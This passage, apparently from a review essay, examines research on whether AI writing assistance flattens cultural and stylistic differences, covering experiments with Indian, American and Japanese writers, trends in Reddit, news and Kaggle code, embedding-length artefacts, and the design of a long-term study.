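Agarwal and colleagues' best-known example is Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. An Indian participant writing without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". They see this as a loss of cultural detail.

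The assisted text still mentions oil lamps and fireworks, though, and we don't know what its author would have written unaided. It describes Diwali more vaguely but includes nothing from another country's festival, so it is closer to narrowing than to absorption.

There is only slight evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided and 5 of the 36 who had suggestions. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 13 of 24 to 16 of 36, and the number who chose sushi rose from none to three. Chance could explain all of these differences. Most participants seem to have kept their own subject and let GPT-4o supply some of the description.

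Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment with similar tasks and 149 participants, reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Indians again used more of the suggested text, which made up 44% of their writing, compared with 18% for Americans. Showing participants a chart of the AI's supposed values before they wrote reduced the share from 36% to 24%. But the reduction was not significant for participants who had first answered questions about their own values, and their texts were slightly more alike than those of people who saw no chart. The similarity scores pool the two countries, so they can't show whether Indian writing moved towards American writing.

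### Drafts that pull in either direction

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the influence can also run the other way. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language, the first without help. For each of the other two, they could edit a complete AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

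The team counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. The Japanese participants used more of them in their unaided emails. The drafts changed the count as follows:

| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that an AI draft influences writers more when it clashes with their culture. A simpler explanation is that AI text made up more than 85% of the average email in every group, so the emails mostly had the draft's style. The change would then be largest for people whose own style was furthest from the draft's.

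So what the model offers matters most. The team chose the drafts with the greatest contrast, and the three models that wrote them were more indirect when prompted in Japanese. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore probably see a smaller change. The analysis also excludes the 36% of Americans and 3% of Japanese who didn't request both drafts.

### Less variety in style

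A much larger study of AI's effect on writing concerns variety within populations, not differences between countries. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local American news articles and summaries of computer science papers. For each text they combined five measures of complexity, such as the range of vocabulary and the distance between related words in a sentence, then calculated how much complexity varied between texts each month.

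This variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was already falling in the computer science summaries and fell faster after the release. Changes in AI use predicted later changes in variation for the stories and the summaries but not for the news.

The study's headline figure, a fall of 21 to 50%, comes from a separate experiment. The team had three models polish 2,000 stories and summaries written before ChatGPT. Variation in complexity usually fell, though it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the summaries. The rewritten texts kept their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs and rated nearly all "very similar".

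A story can lose its author's quirks in this way without taking on another country's customs, so the result isn't evidence of cultural flattening between countries. The nearest parallel in the study involves political parties. The team trained programs to guess US Congress members' parties from their speeches. After a model rewrote the speeches, the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats.

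### Similar code, different approaches

People can also use more similar wording without having more similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) looked for both kinds of convergence in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website.

The clearest convergence was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used it. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and rose by about 1.2 afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later period, but in the regression this is the increase on top of the earlier trend.)

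Burtch then compared the programs in two ways, by their literal wording and by embeddings designed to capture their approach. After ChatGPT's release, the average difference in wording within a contest fell by 0.0017 a month, from about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend in the difference in approach did not change significantly, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as wording did.

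A second measure, the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs vary, gives better support. This number fell for wording, and the confidence interval for approach rules out a fall of similar size. Contests with more signs of AI use did have somewhat more similar approaches, but the association was about half as strong as for wording.

Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI. For example, a contestant chooses the algorithm but lets the AI pick the random seed. Something similar may have happened in the Indian experiment, where a participant who had decided to write about Diwali could still let GPT-4o describe how people celebrate it. If so, customs are most at risk of being flattened when writers don't think them worth specifying.

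### When longer texts look more alike

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, argue that some reported convergence is only a change in how much people write. Longer texts appear more similar because their embeddings lie closer to a common direction. With embeddings from DeBERTa, an older language model, random pairs of Reddit comments under 15 words have an average similarity of 0.88, while pairs of comments over 120 words average 0.97. If a forum's users wrote one-line comments in 2022 and long ones in 2024, on equally varied subjects, the forum would seem to have become much more uniform even if nobody's views had changed.

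To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. Average similarity was 0.064 higher at 150 words than at 10, a difference eight times the apparent rise in uniformity among conservatives that Liu had reported in an earlier study. The effect varied with the embedding model and was small for one trained to compare sentences.

The objection hardly applies to the experiment with Indians and Americans. The texts in all four groups were similar in length, and the team used embeddings designed for comparing texts. In a review of 31 studies, Liu and Shu judged none of the one-off comparisons with such embeddings to be at risk. The objection doesn't apply to the email experiment either, because its results are based on counts of words and phrases.

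Sourati and colleagues use cosine similarity only to check that meaning survived, so the objection doesn't apply directly to their main result. But two of their five measures, the share of distinct words in a text and the number of words that occur only once, also depend on length. More uniform text lengths could therefore remove part of the variation in complexity.

Burtch's comparison of approaches is the most vulnerable to differences in text length, because it tracks similarity over several years. Liu and Shu found no study of this kind that adjusted the similarity itself for length. They also note that Burtch centres the embeddings by subtracting their average. When Liu and Shu centred and rescaled data from an earlier experiment on AI-assisted stories, a real increase in similarity appeared as a decrease. Burtch's finding on approach therefore needs a check for length and centring,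 whereas the finding on the number 42 is a simple count.

### What users report

In Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey of 81 people from over 22 countries, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. People who wrote in Hindi or Punjabi complained of Western norms in the answers, and users of Egyptian Arabic, Korean, Japanese and other languages complained of Western accounts of history. Other failures look more like gaps in knowledge, such as when one person couldn't find out in Kajkavian, a regional language of Croatia, whether the number 11 tram was running.

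In the survey, 89.5% of respondents whose main language wasn't English switched to another language, usually English, when using AI. They did so mainly because they expected better answers.

Cohere recruited the respondents through social media and research contacts, and half of them work in technology, so the percentages aren't representative of any country. Cohere also reports that 67% feared AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but that figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale. The complaints show that some users notice Western framing, but not that they adopt it.

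*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, a 2026 survey in many countries, found that people across the countries surveyed considered an inaccurate answer about their culture more harmful than no answer. By that standard, describing a less-documented country as if it were a dominant one is worse than admitting ignorance.

### Reasons to expect resistance

People who notice a mismatch can correct it. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) describes Korean users looking for ways to stop ChatGPT from addressing them too informally. The Japanese employees kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one. Burtch adds that some settings reward people for being different, as Kaggle does with its rankings.

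Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically what happens when writers keep some attachment to their own style. With a model that doesn't change, each writer eventually settles at:

final style = (1 − *λ*) × preferred style + *λ* × model's style

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly writers are pressed to conform to the model. Suppose one writer prefers to apologise in 10% of emails and another in 50%, while the model does so in 20%. If *λ* is 0.5, the writers end up at 15% and 35%. The gap between them halves, but further use never closes it. Retraining the model on what people write changes how often each writer ends up apologising but not the gap between them, as long as everyone conforms equally. Personalised models can also preserve differences.

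This is a theory with simulations, and it assumes that preferred styles never change. But Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive AI-written emails may adjust their own expectations and norms over time, though their single-session experiment didn't test this. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that people may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer gains clarity but doesn't consider what others lose when a distinctive style disappears.

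### What a long-term study would have to measure

Whether preferences change is a question for a study lasting years. Records of AI use would not be enough. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), for example, analyses the conversations of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but it observes what users ask and not what effect the answers have. A long-term study would need to collect writing that people produce without AI, before and after a long period of use, and compare them with people who used it little or not at all:

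effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

To detect absorption, the study would have to track particular customs as well as style, and include thinly documented countries alongside their better-documented neighbours. It should also include people who know little about those countries, such as foreigners and children. The participants in the Indian experiment could recognise a bad suggestion because they were writing about their own lives, but a foreigner reading about Mongolia often can't.

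Suppose researchers ask people outside Mongolia to describe its new year, and mentions of red envelopes rise from 5% to 15% among AI users and from 5% to 9% among non-users. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 6 percentage points. As in tests of models, the researchers would also have to check descriptions of the Chinese new year for Mongolian customs and ask Mongolians which customs are foreign. They would also need to record what the models told the users.

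Finding out whether Mongolian families themselves adopt red envelopes would take longer and require surveys of what they do at new year. Any change would also be harder to attribute to AI, because Chinese customs can reach Mongolia through trade, television and travel. Randomly assigning people to use or avoid AI would help separate these influences, but few would agree to avoid it for years.
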